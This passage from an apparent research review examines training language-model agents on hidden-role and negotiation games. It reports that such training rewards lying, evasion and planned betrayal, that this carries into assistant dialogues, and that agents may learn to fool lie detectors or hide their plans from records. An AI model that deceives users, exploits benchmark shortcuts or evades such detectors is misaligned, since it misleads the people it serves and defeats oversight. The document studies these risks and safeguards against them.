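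That benefit is also less certain than it looks in the table. The 54% for Qwen3-4B comes from the best saved version of the model in the main run, which the researchers picked using the same held-out games. When they repeated the run, the new model did just as well on the trained games. On the held-out games, it reached 51% after 60 updates but fell to 38% by update 180, no better than the untrained model. Ten further runs with half as many games per update averaged 46% at a fixed stopping point. Someone using this method should probably expect a gain of about 6 points over imitation, rather than the 15 points in the main run, with a fair chance of a larger or smaller gain.

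He and colleagues also entered the models in 17 competitive social games against nine other models. Reinforcement learning improved results mostly in hidden-role games, and in bargaining games for two of the three model sizes. Results in bluffing games, social-strategy games and simple matrix games didn't change significantly. So far, the skills carry over mainly to games with a similar structure.

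### What the trained players did differently

In Werewolves, a player called the Seer learns each night whether one other player is a werewolf. Seers played by Qwen3-4B announced these results in 35% of their speeches after imitation learning and 63% after reinforcement learning. The share of rounds in which the villagers all voted for the same person also rose, from 35% to 64%. In 37 of 60 games, the villagers all voted for a werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those 37.

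Some of this coordination looks odd. In one game, the Seer said that two players were suspicious because they wanted to target a villager named Shirley. The other villagers repeated the speech almost word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. They then voted out a werewolf. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% of the model's speeches to a peak of 52%. Repetition is a good strategy for a team of copies because it gets everyone to vote together. No people played in these games, but human teammates might find it baffling or suspicious.

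Players on the hidden side told fewer outright falsehoods, down from 13% of speeches to 8%, but accused players they knew to be innocent more often, up from 22% to 34%. An accusation is harder to disprove than a false claim about what happened. A similar shift from false statements to concealment and evasion appeared in ordinary assistant dialogues.

The majority side's gains also carried over better to a new opponent than the hidden side's. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never played before, the majority side's win rate rose from 41% to 57% during reinforcement learning, almost the same improvement as against Gemma. The hidden side had improved from 52% to 74% against Gemma, but against Qwen it won 37.5% of games both before and after. It had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular, whereas finding the hidden player seems to be a more general skill, at least among language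 models.

### Signs of overtraining

When He and colleagues extended the main run from 180 to 240 updates, the win rate rose from 81% to 86% on trained games but fell from 54% to 45% on held-out games. Someone tracking only the trained games would have thought the model was still improving.

The losses were concentrated among hidden players in the unfamiliar games. Spies in Resistance win by making missions fail. When they had the chance, they did so 98% of the time at 180 updates but only 60% at 240, and their wins fell from 52 games out of 60 to 27. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word but, if caught, can still win by guessing it. The share of correct guesses fell from 92% to 37%. One caught Chameleon announced "I need to eat some cheese" and then gave its own earlier clue as the answer.

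Two other measures gave some warning. The share of invalid moves in held-out games rose from 0.6% after imitation to 5.9% at 180 updates and 8.7% at 240. In the trained games, the share of speeches that reused a template from another game, changing only the names, rose from 9% to 18%. Copying was a poor warning sign because it peaked at 120 updates and was falling by the time the held-out results got worse.

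### How both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues found that wins alone don't reliably teach a model to play hidden-role games, while He and colleagues concluded that wins are a sufficient training signal. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

He et al. first trained their model to imitate strong players, so it could already win more than half its games on the trained set. Zhang et al. describe no such stage. He et al. also compared eight attempts at the same deal, with the same roles and seats, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. In Zhang et al.'s experiments, the model's role kept changing. If a comparison mixes easy and hard roles, some of a game's apparent advantage comes from the role rather than from how well the model played.

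The studies also measured different things. Zhang's win rates are for one trained player among untrained players, while those reported by He are for a whole team of trained copies, which can win by voting together even if no member reads people especially well. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

The conclusions also partly agree. Rewarding wins made models much better at the games they practised in all of He's runs that had a good start and enough games. It did not reliably make them better at new games, since one run lost its entire gain. This fits Zhang's view that final results are a poor way to teach a general skill, even if they can teach a particular game.

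### Who should play the other seats

The hypothesis favours self-play, but language models that train with copies of themselves can develop private conventions, as DORA did. When Sarkar and colleagues let all the crewmates learn together, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke, the imposter. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail as soon as an imposter kept quiet or a crewmate spoke. Sarkar and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping one crewmate's model fixed during training, so that the others had to play with a partner that didn't adapt to them.

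He and colleagues compared three arrangements, starting from the same imitation model. When Qwen3-4B learned in a single seat, it reached the 81% on trained games and 54% on held-out games reported above. When it controlled its whole team, it did about as well on trained games, at 80%, but fell to about 47% on held-out ones. In full self-play, where it controlled both teams, it reached 69% and 43% after 40 updates. Near update 90, the self-play model began producing endless text, and restarting the run didn't help. All 12 single-seat runs finished normally.

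Jiang, Shi and colleagues (February 2026) take self-play furthest in *One Model, All Roles* (OMAR), where one model speaks for every participant in a conversation at once. They trained Qwen3-4B this way on Werewolf. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1 and the losers 0, with a discount for players eliminated early. When the trained model played as the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55% to 72%.

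Jiang and colleagues also report that 59% of surviving werewolves concealed their identity effectively, compared with 35% of eliminated ones. This suggests that concealment helps a werewolf survive, but not that training taught werewolves to conceal their identity, because the comparison is between players in the same games rather than before and after training.

One team always wins a game like Werewolf, however badly everyone plays, so self-play rewards the winning team's messages even when all the players talk nonsense. To prevent this, the researchers first had the model imitate human experts, then used GPT-5 to withhold credit from poor messages, and stopped training when too many messages failed the check. They report that training easily failed without these measures. OMAR therefore depends on human examples and a language-model judge as well as self-play.

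Liu and colleagues seem to disagree with He's team about fixed opponents. In Liu's two-player games, a model trained against a fixed opponent from the Gemini family went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but it gained less on reasoning tests than a model trained by self-play. Liu's team thinks the first model had learned to exploit its opponent. The findings may be compatible, because in two-player games with strictly opposed interests there are no teammates to form a private convention with. Gemma was also strong enough to keep He's model learning for a long time. By the time that model was winning more than 80% of its practice games, further training was making it worse at new games, as one would expect if it had begun to exploit Gemma's habits.

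### Whether leading laboratories train this way

Some large AI developers have published such work. Meta described how it trained Cicero's planner through self-play. Researchers at Microsoft co-wrote the OMAR paper, and researchers at Alibaba co-wrote the one by Zhang and colleagues. These two teams trained small open models, and neither reports using the method in a commercial product. Their papers therefore don't show whether any leading laboratory uses social games to train its main models.

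### Choices for a builder

A builder first has to choose what to reward. Wins are easy to score and hard to dispute, but an agent learns slowly from them because everything it did in a winning game gets credit, whether or not it helped. An agent learns faster from rewards for particular skills, if the program running the game knows the right answers, as it does when it has assigned hidden roles. Diplomacy has no hidden roles, but a builder could reward an agent for predicting the other players' orders, which everyone sees at the end of the turn. Rewarding influence would mean comparing what a player intended to do before and after a message. This is easy when the other players are programs that can report their plans, but a successful lie would earn the same reward as a good argument.

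A mixture of opponents looks safer than either extreme. Frozen teammates discourage private conventions, and several different opponents make it harder for the learner to exploit one opponent's habits. If the learner wins nearly every game, the builder can add stronger opponents or more recent copies of the learner. The results from He for the hidden side suggest that variety matters most for deception, although a builder may not want that skill to carry over.

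Training on three hidden-role games helped mostly with other hidden-role games, so an agent meant to negotiate should practise games in which players bargain and form changing alliances. Adding a different kind of game would probably help more than adding a fourth game about finding a traitor. Each new game also leaves less training time for the others, and too few games have been tested to show how many are enough.

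Deciding when to stop training requires games that were not used in training. The builder should use one set of these games to choose the checkpoint and another to report the result, because picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain. With six spare games, three could serve each purpose. Repeating the whole run at least once is also worthwhile, because the same recipe reached 54% on new games in one run but ended at 38% in the next. A builder who looked only at scores on the trained games would not have seen the difference.

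## Limiting manipulation in what the training rewards

A program that learns to negotiate by winning games will also learn to change what people believe, because their beliefs affect its score. In Diplomacy, a player's score depends on the orders that others give, and those depend partly on what the others expect to happen. If the program has settled on its own orders *a*, its expected score from sending message *m* is

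*U*(*m*) = Σ *P*(*b* | *m*) × *u*(*a*, *b*),

where the sum runs over the orders *b* that the listener might give, and *u* is the program's score. Training on wins makes messages with a high *U*(*m*) more likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the message is true or whether the listener benefits from believing it.

Suppose the program plays Germany, and England can either keep its fleet in the North Sea or send it to Norway. In this invented example, attacking the North Sea is worth 24% to Germany if the fleet leaves and 16% if it stays. Supporting England's move to Norway is worth 22% if the fleet leaves and 18% if it stays.

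| Germany's plan | Message to England | Chance that the fleet leaves | Germany's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the North Sea | Announces the attack (true) | 10% | 16.8% |
| Attack the North Sea | Promises peace (false) | 70% | 21.6% |
| Support England into Norway | Offers support (true) | 80% | 21.2% |
| Support England into Norway | Says it will oppose the move (false) | 20% | 18.8% |

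The same reward favours lying under the first plan and honesty under the second. A program trained on both would probably tell its allies the truth and lie to the players it was about to attack. Retaliation would make the lie less valuable only if England survives long enough to retaliate and the training connects the resulting loss to the message.

Cicero's dialogue model had no such reward, but one of its filters favoured messages that would "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent", as Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in their supplement. If developers used that filter's estimate as a training signal, the program would learn to persuade people by whatever means worked.

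### The Cicero team on manipulation and disclosure

In a short discussion of manipulation in the supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn to "nudge its conversational partner to achieve a particular objective". They consider the risk from Cicero's intents limited because these cover only plans in a board game. But they say similar technology could be used to teach someone a skill or to cheat them out of money. As possible safeguards, they mention research on recognising machine-written text and rules that make bots identify themselves in commercial or political settings. They want more research of this kind before anyone deploys the technology in the real world.

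One objection is that only Cicero's intents were limited to moves. Its messages also included false excuses, which helped it keep allies it had just let down. Another objection is that neither safeguard changes what the agent gains from misleading people. Someone who knows they are talking to a machine can still believe its false promise.

Both of the team's reasons for not telling players they faced a machine are open to objection. The first was to see whether Cicero could pass as human, but an agent can negotiate well without doing so, and the test depended on a false belief the players had not agreed to. The team could have recruited people who accepted beforehand that a program might be playing, as Meta had done for the Diplodocus tournament.

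The second reason was that players might favour or attack a known program regardless of how it played. The worry is reasonable, but an agent that must identify itself in ordinary use will face the same treatment, so a score earned while players didn't know about it is a poor guide to how it would perform. A compromise would be to tell players that a program is in the game without saying which player it is, though Cicero's messages might have identified it more easily than Diplodocus's moves did.

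The team told everyone after the study, but by then it was too late for anyone to decline to play against a machine.

### Whether winning requires lying

Some games require deception. In Patel's tournament, for example, the evil team has to hide who the Demon is. Diplomacy has no role that requires deception, and Carter (2026), in *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator*, reports that its professional scene "contends that elite players can win without lying". This is the opinion of players rather than a count of games, but it agrees with what Goff said about Cicero. The most successful models in Every's games did lie, though they may not have needed to.

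One argument for honest play is that a player who could profit from betraying an ally can openly ask for something in return for staying loyal. The victim usually loses more from a betrayal than the traitor gains, because a war between two neighbours helps everyone else. This leaves room for a deal that both players prefer to betrayal. Here is an invented example in which Austria could attack its ally Italy.

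| Outcome | Austria's expected score | Italy's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The alliance continues unchanged | 20% | 20% |
| Austria attacks without warning | 24% | 8% |
| Austria attacks after warning Italy | 21% | 15% |
| Italy gives up some territory and Austria doesn't attack | 23% | 17% |

The last row is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose a fair agreement by maximising the product of the two players' gains over what they would get without a deal. If the deal fails, Austria attacks an ally that is now prepared, which gives the two players 21% and 15%. The deal gives each of them two percentage points more.

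Austria therefore gets almost as much from an honest threat as from a surprise attack, and Italy keeps more than twice as much. The surprise attack still gets Austria one point more, because Austria loses the advantage of surprise when it starts to bargain. Austria does better by being honest only if betrayal would lose it more than a point in some other way, such as by making other players distrust it.

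The bargain can also fail because Italy has no suitable territory to offer, or because Austria takes the territory and attacks anyway. If the attack would give Austria its 18th centre, Austria would score 100%, and no ally could offer it as much. So skilled players may rarely need to lie, but a program trained to win will still encounter positions in which lying helps.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested how much honest bargaining can help. They took agents trained for no-press Diplomacy and let them agree on contracts for the next turn, without using English. In one version, two players could agree only not to attack each other. In the other, they proposed exact orders for both sides, simulated the results and used Nash bargaining to choose among them. When nobody could break a contract, agents that agreed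 on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as identical agents that couldn't communicate, and agents with peace contracts won up to 56% more often.

### Whether habits from games reach ordinary dialogue

Deception learned in games matters much more if it carries over to other settings. He and colleagues tested whether it does with AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product it is selling. They ran 290 dialogues with Qwen3-4B at each stage of its training on hidden-role games. Another model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged whether the assistant had been truthful, told a partial lie by concealing or evading something, or stated an outright falsehood.

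| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates on wins | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates on wins | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Training on wins did not significantly change the model's truthfulness from its level after imitation, but it replaced many outright falsehoods with partial lies. Falsehoods fell by 15.9 points between imitation and the last stage (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5). In the games, the same model had moved from false statements towards accusations that nobody could disprove, so it may have carried over a tendency towards deception that is hard to check.

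That explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers did not train a comparison model on wins in a game without deception, so some of the change could come from reinforcement learning in general. The trained model also failed to act on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation, and a judge might mistake some of these failures for evasion. Imitation alone cut the average reply from 672 characters to 371 and made the model more likely to mention the problem.

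The model stated falsehoods in most of the dialogues before it had played any games of Werewolf, so the results don't show that playing turns an honest assistant into a liar. Counting only outright falsehoods would be misleading, because by that measure the model became much more honest. It is unknown whether larger models would change in the same way. He and colleagues cite work in which negotiation training carried over best between tasks with a similar structure, so practice in bargaining games might affect a sales assistant more than practice in Werewolf does.

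### Basing messages on real plans

Cicero's designers relied on this remedy. It worked fairly well against broken promises about the current turn, but much less well against broken longer-term promises, misleading silences and false excuses.

It might be weaker still if a builder trained the whole agent to win, because the agent would gain from getting around the rule. It could learn to make a promise while its plan was still peaceful and decide to attack only afterwards. Each message would match the plan at the time, but the listener would be no better off than if the agent had lied. The builder could close this gap by requiring the agent to tell the listener whenever it drops a promised move, and counting a failure to do so as a broken promise.

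### Punishing broken agreements

Kramár and colleagues next allowed agents to break their contracts. One type, the Conditional Deviator, assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the moves that would benefit it most, even if they broke the contract. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The researchers then tried two defences. Some agents refused to make any more agreements with a player who had broken one. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, also tried to hurt that player for the rest of the game by choosing actions that maximised

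*V*ᵢ − α × *V*ⱼ,

where *V*ᵢ is the agent's own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the offender's, and α is the weight on punishment. The team set α at 1. Suppose one action gives the agent a 20% chance and the offender 25%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. An agent that cares only about winning takes the first. A Sanctioning Agent takes the second, because 17 − 15 is more than 20 − 25.

Refusing to talk to agents that broke contracts reduced the advantage of breaking them, and punishing those agents reduced it further. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the Sanctioning Agents. In this experiment, promises were credible because agents retaliated when they were broken, a behavior DORA had failed to allow for.

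The researchers also optimised a deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. This Learned Deviator kept its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one was high enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was low enough. It kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of those that specified exact orders. With peace contracts, it first broke one on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke a contract. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents with peace contracts, and 1.0% more often with contracts that specified exact orders.

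The punishment therefore removed nearly all of the broken contracts and most of the profit from breaking them. The remaining betrayals came when they did the most damage, and an audit could easily miss them. If an agent breaks 0.2% of its contracts, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 55% chance of finding none broken.

Punishment also reduces the punishing agent's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to stable, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or begin to cheat. The Learned Deviator adjusted only two thresholds, and a more flexible one might have found better opportunities. Detection was perfect because every contract listed the permitted actions and everyone saw the orders, but checking orders against a list would not detect a feigned friendship or a false excuse.

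### Changing the payoffs

A builder can instead change the game so that players gain less from betrayal. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) argue that the standard game is a poor place to learn cooperation among all players, because the total score is fixed and an alliance can gain only what other players lose. They expect skilled players to put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining others.

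In their version, players earn welfare points each winter equal to the centres they hold minus the units they have. The game ends after a fixed number of years instead of when someone reaches 18 centres. Players try to collect as many points as they can, and there is no winner. A power with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, but if it keeps only two units it earns three points. If every power disarmed completely, the seven together would earn 34 points a year.

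Disarming makes a player's centres easier to seize, so players need agreements they can trust. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the game with at least six players, disarming early can be an equilibrium and leaves everyone better off than disarming late. The proof relies on the other players seizing the centres of anyone who breaks the agreement.

The researchers compared the two games using language models that received instructions but no training. Players took far fewer centres from each other in Welfare Diplomacy. GPT-4, the best of these 2023 models, often disarmed and collected many points when it played all seven powers.

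It was also easy to exploit. The team built an agent that played peacefully until the others had disarmed or three years had passed, then conquered its neighbours and disarmed to collect points from the larger territory. In an invented example, a peaceful power that earns three points a year has 30 after ten years. An exploiter could earn nine in the first three years, nothing during three years of war, and ten a year for the last four from 12 centres guarded by two units, for a total of 49.

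Even one such exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The other players kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had begun to attack, and they failed to organise a joint defence. Changing the payoffs reduced the incentive to betray, but it also made players trusting enough for one exploiter to take their centres, so a builder would need to add something like Kramár's punishment. These experiments measured stolen centres rather than lies, and nobody trained an agent on the new rewards, so it isn't known whether such training would make an agent more honest.

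Some evidence suggests that players use talk productively under these rules. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) ran four-year games with a newer model, Gemma-4-31B, in all seven seats. Welfare was higher when the players exchanged meaningful messages than when they were silent or received random ones. In games with machine translation, conflicts were more common when the translator more often turned "disarmament" into its opposite.

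### Playing repeatedly

Repeated play makes betrayal less rewarding because the victim can respond in the next round. Suppose two players each get 3 points for cooperating and 1 if both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0. One betrayal gains 2 points. If the partner then stops cooperating, the traitor loses 2 points in every later round. Over ten rounds, a betrayal in round 8 loses 2 points overall, one in round 9 breaks even, and one in round 10 gains 2. The Learned Deviator's late betrayals follow the same logic.

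*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested how talk affects repeated play. Cheap talk is communication that doesn't directly change the payoffs and binds nobody, like the promises in Diplomacy. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played 19,200 ten-round matches across four games, each with a different arrangement of these payoff values. In half the matches, each player sent one sentence before every round. The players did not know how many rounds there would be.

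Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, both players also chose the cooperative action 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

Most of the increase in stability came from two models, Qwen and Granite, which had been switching back and forth in more than 90% of rounds. Switching fell by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. More importantly, the study measured whether players stuck to an action, not whether they told the truth, so a player that promises to cooperate and betrays its partner in every round counts as perfectly stable.

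*When Agents Lie* (2026) describes repeated games in which language models first wrote a private plan, then publicly announced an action, and then acted. When the models acted differently from what they had announced, they had usually planned to do so. In the conditions with the most deception, they had already written more than 90% of the deviations into their private plans. Playing ten rounds with the same partners did not prevent these planned deviations.

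Repetition probably works best when players can recognise each other and don't know when the last round will come. Meta's no-press tournament ended games at a random point, which made a last-turn betrayal riskier. Developers could also let reputations carry over from one game to the next, as Kramár and colleagues suggest. This wasn't possible in Cicero's league because the players were anonymous.

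### Penalising the lies that a detector catches

The most direct remedy is to subtract points for lying. If a lie gains *g* points, a detector catches it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *c*, then lying still pays whenever

*g* > *p* × *c*.

The counterfactual detector caught 23.8% of lies, so the penalty for a lie worth 8 points would have to exceed 8/0.238, or about 34 points, to deter it. But the chance of detection isn't the same for every lie. If it is close to zero for false excuses and false declarations of friendship, no practical penalty would deter them, and training would shift the agent towards them.

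The hidden players that He and colleagues trained made a similar shift without any explicit penalty, probably because opponents could use the public record to expose false claims.

If a penalty is based on the answers of a detector with many false alarms, such as the small Llama model, an agent could protect its score by saying as little as possible.

Comparing messages with the agent's recorded plans would catch more lies than reading the messages alone. But if the comparison affects the reward, the agent may learn to keep plans that would expose its lies out of the record, and the builder would lose the best evidence of what it intended. It seems safer to use one lie detector for training and reserve a second detector and the plan records for testing. If the first detector finds fewer lies during training while the second finds just as many, the agent has learned to evade the first detector.

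## Testing for theory of mind

A program can mislead people without any idea of what they believe, just as a harmless fly with a wasp's stripes misleads birds. But the program needs some form of theory of mind to mislead them on purpose, or to notice that an ally has misunderstood a plan. Cicero's league score doesn't show whether it had a theory of mind, because an agent can win by predicting moves well without representing anyone's thoughts.

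### What a test can show

A test of theory of mind may measure any of three abilities:

- predicting what someone will do;
- representing what they believe, including beliefs that are false;
- using that representation to choose one's own actions, even with an unfamiliar partner.

A person can have one of these abilities without another. Someone may know that a neighbour leaves the house at eight every morning without knowing why. A spectator at a poker table may see exactly what one player wrongly believes, but still bet badly against that player after joining the game.

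Psychologists use the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983, to test whether someone can represent another person's beliefs. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. A child who has watched this has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it. Children begin to get this right at about age four.

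*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) takes two conditions for a valid test from earlier work in psychology. The test must require the subject to keep another person's mental state separate from its own, and no simpler process should be enough to pass. The story of Sally and Anne meets the first condition because Anne moves the marble without Sally knowing. If Anne had left it alone, a child could answer correctly just by saying where it was. The story may not meet the second condition for a language model, which has probably read many versions of it and could pass by naming the place where the object started.

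Harder versions of the test involve beliefs about beliefs. If Sally secretly watches through the window, she knows where the marble is, but Anne thinks she doesn't. "Where does Anne expect Sally to look?" is a second-order question.

### What Cicero represents

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations", but its planner has no variable for a belief. It has probabilities of moves and estimates of scores, and some of these partly serve the purpose of a record of beliefs. Suppose Cicero is playing France and has to predict England's moves.

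| What a person might keep track of | What Cicero has instead |
|---|---|
| What England will do this turn | A probability for each of England's likely moves |
| What England wants | An estimate of England's final score |
| What England has heard | The conversation between England and France |
| What England expects France to do | A predicted policy for France, based on that conversation |
| What England expects Russia to do | Russia's policy from self-play, which takes no account of messages |
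| Whether England is lying | No separate estimate |
| How England feels about an earlier betrayal | Only what the network picks up from recent moves and messages |

The predicted policy for Cicero's own power is the closest thing in the design to a false belief. Suppose Cicero is playing France and has agreed on peace with England, and its calculation for the two powers has France keeping the peace 80% of the time. England's predicted moves are then a good response to a mostly peaceful France. Cicero may have decided to attack because of conversations that England never saw, but the calculation still uses the peaceful France. Cicero therefore predicts that England will leave itself open, which a person would describe as England wrongly expecting peace.

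The best argument that Cicero has a working theory of mind is that its predictions depend on what each player wants and has had a chance to hear, and that it acts on those predictions. It did this with 82 people it had not trained with. On this view, Cicero can have a theory of mind without a separate variable labelled "belief", just as someone can do arithmetic without showing their working.

The opposing argument is that Cicero has only learned which orders tend to follow which words. For instance, Russia's false thanks for a convoy changed the anchor's prediction of England's own move. A player who tracked beliefs would have noticed that the message couldn't change what England had decided. Planning limits the damage from such mistakes, but it does so by checking the value of moves rather than players' beliefs.

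Cicero's stand-in for beliefs is also narrow. If France convinces Germany that Russia is about to attack, Germany's anchor may shift towards defence, because people who receive such warnings tend to defend. But the planner calculates the value of each German move against Russia's usual policy, so it doesn't calculate what Germany would do if the warning were true. Cicero also considers talk only in terms of the current turn's moves, so it can't work out that breaking a promise now will make England doubt the next one.

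Cicero therefore predicts behaviour well and has a limited substitute for representing one kind of belief, which is what another player expects Cicero to do. Whether that counts as a theory of mind depends partly on the definition. It is more useful to test where the substitute would fail.

### Language models and false-belief questions

General language models have no planner to inspect, so researchers have mostly tested them with stories and questions. According to *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of such tests, two research groups reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief tasks, and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged without being trained for. Ullman replied the same year that GPT-3.5 failed when the stories changed in ways a person would find trivial. Critics compared the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading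 its questioner's body language. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues published another widely cited comparison of models with people, also based on questions rather than interaction.

Newer models pass the original tests. De Haan and colleagues gave GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek's R1 three versions of the Sally-Anne story, along with second-order versions, and all three models answered every question correctly. The researchers also wrote 14 new stories using the kinds of changes that had made the older model fail. Claude scored 10 out of 14 when it could reason before answering and 7 when it couldn't. GPT-5 scored 9.5 and R1 scored 9.

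Most of the lost points came from four stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The intended answer is presumably that Adu would see the flower on the suitcase straight away, since it wasn't inside anything.

De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the change is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude's explanation also fits a simpler account, in which Claude recognised a familiar story and gave the usual answer. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers, rather than giving them a new form of theory of mind. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested and may no longer make these mistakes.

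Theory of mind seems to be harder for models in conversations than in stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which models play characters and write down each character's thoughts before speaking. Other models then answer questions about what the characters believed, wanted or felt. Even strong models did worse than people, especially on questions about false beliefs.

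### Training on the questions

If a model answers such questions badly, a developer can reward it for right answers. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, did this with reinforcement learning. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, then tested whether what a model learns extends to other questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 900 examples from each of three question sets, alone and in combination. One set, *FANToM* (2023), uses conversations that characters join and leave, so some of them miss what the others said.

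| Test | Before training | After training on FANToM |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM questions with two possible answers | 27.0% | 91.5% |
| FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| Stories from another set, OpenToM | 59.2% | 59.9% |

The list questions use the same conversations and ask, for instance, which characters know a fact. A model that had learned to track who knew what should have done better on them too. The starting score of 27% is also suspicious, because guessing between two answers should give about 50%. The untrained model may have assumed that every character knew everything. If so, it could have improved a lot just by learning to give the opposite answer.

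Results were stranger on Hi-ToM, a set of questions that go up to the fourth order, such as "Where does Nathan think Emma thinks Jack thinks Ava thinks the beans are?" Before training, the model got 66% of first-order questions and 34% of fourth-order questions right. After training on only the first three orders, it got 73% of first-order questions and 94% of fourth-order questions right. People find such questions harder as the order rises, so Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had found a pattern in the stories.

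Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a likely pattern in Hi-ToM: the answer is nearly always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. To answer the question about the beans, a model only has to find where they were when Nathan left, and can ignore Emma, Jack and Ava. This rule gives the right answer to 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

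Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight question sets they examined, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. They then trained the same model on sets without shortcuts. On OpenToM, its score rose from 46% to 83% when it learned from correct answers, and to 89% when reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching them through written reasoning. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning raised the score to only 79%. The model had practised on questions from the same set, so these scores alone don't show a general skill, but Zhong and colleagues also report better results on unfamiliar sets.

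The two groups' results are compatible. Reinforcement teaches a model whatever earns the reward most reliably, and if a shortcut does that, training doesn't push the model to learn anything harder. The published version of Sarangi and Salam's work, *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (2026), reports that training did sometimes improve results on unfamiliar questions, but these gains appeared unpredictably during training and didn't extend to other unfamiliar sets. Sarangi and Salam tested only small models, and a larger one might learn something more general from the same questions.

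Zhang and colleagues' gains in identifying teams in Avalon are also limited evidence of theory of mind. A player's team is a fact about the game, so a model can infer it without working out what anyone believes.

### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that even a perfect set of questions would miss what matters most in practice: functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. They distinguish this from literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. Tests designed for people don't need to measure both, because someone who expects an opponent to play Rock can be relied on to play Paper. Riemer and colleagues show that language models can't be relied on to adapt in this way.

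In one experiment, a model played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so a perfect player would earn 1 point per round. Regret is the gap between that score and a player's average, so random play, which averages 0, has a regret of 1. The researchers also asked the model to predict the opponent's next move and calculated what its regret would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

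| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama-2 correctly predicted its opponent's next move almost every time but still played about as well as chance. It chose Rock, Paper and Scissors roughly equally often, which is the right strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern but a poor one against an opponent who always plays Rock. Forgetting to make a prediction does not fully explain the failure, because a later model, Llama-3 70B, still had a regret of 0.24 when the researchers told it exactly what its opponent would do next.

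The distilled reasoning model, by contrast, played almost perfectly but predicted badly, so a test made up of questions would have underrated it. Its skill was also fragile, and its regret rose to 0.91 against an opponent that reacted to earlier moves.

These were open models from 2023 to early 2025. Current ones would presumably beat an opponent that always plays Rock, but the distinction still matters, and *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the same problem a "knowing-doing gap".

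However, the experiment doesn't test for beliefs either. The simple learning program did very well by keeping a table of what had happened, and nobody would say it understood its opponent. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they think a capability should be judged by the problem it solves, and adapting to a partner doesn't require an explicit model of the partner's mind. By that standard, Cicero's lack of a variable for beliefs doesn't rule out theory of mind. But a player who only counts past moves won't anticipate another player changing plans after learning something new, which happens all the time in Diplomacy.

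### Watching a game and forecasting a rival

In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had the model watch a game rather than play in it. The model watched two programs play 200 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors and had to name each program's strategy from a list of 19. The table shows how often it got both right.

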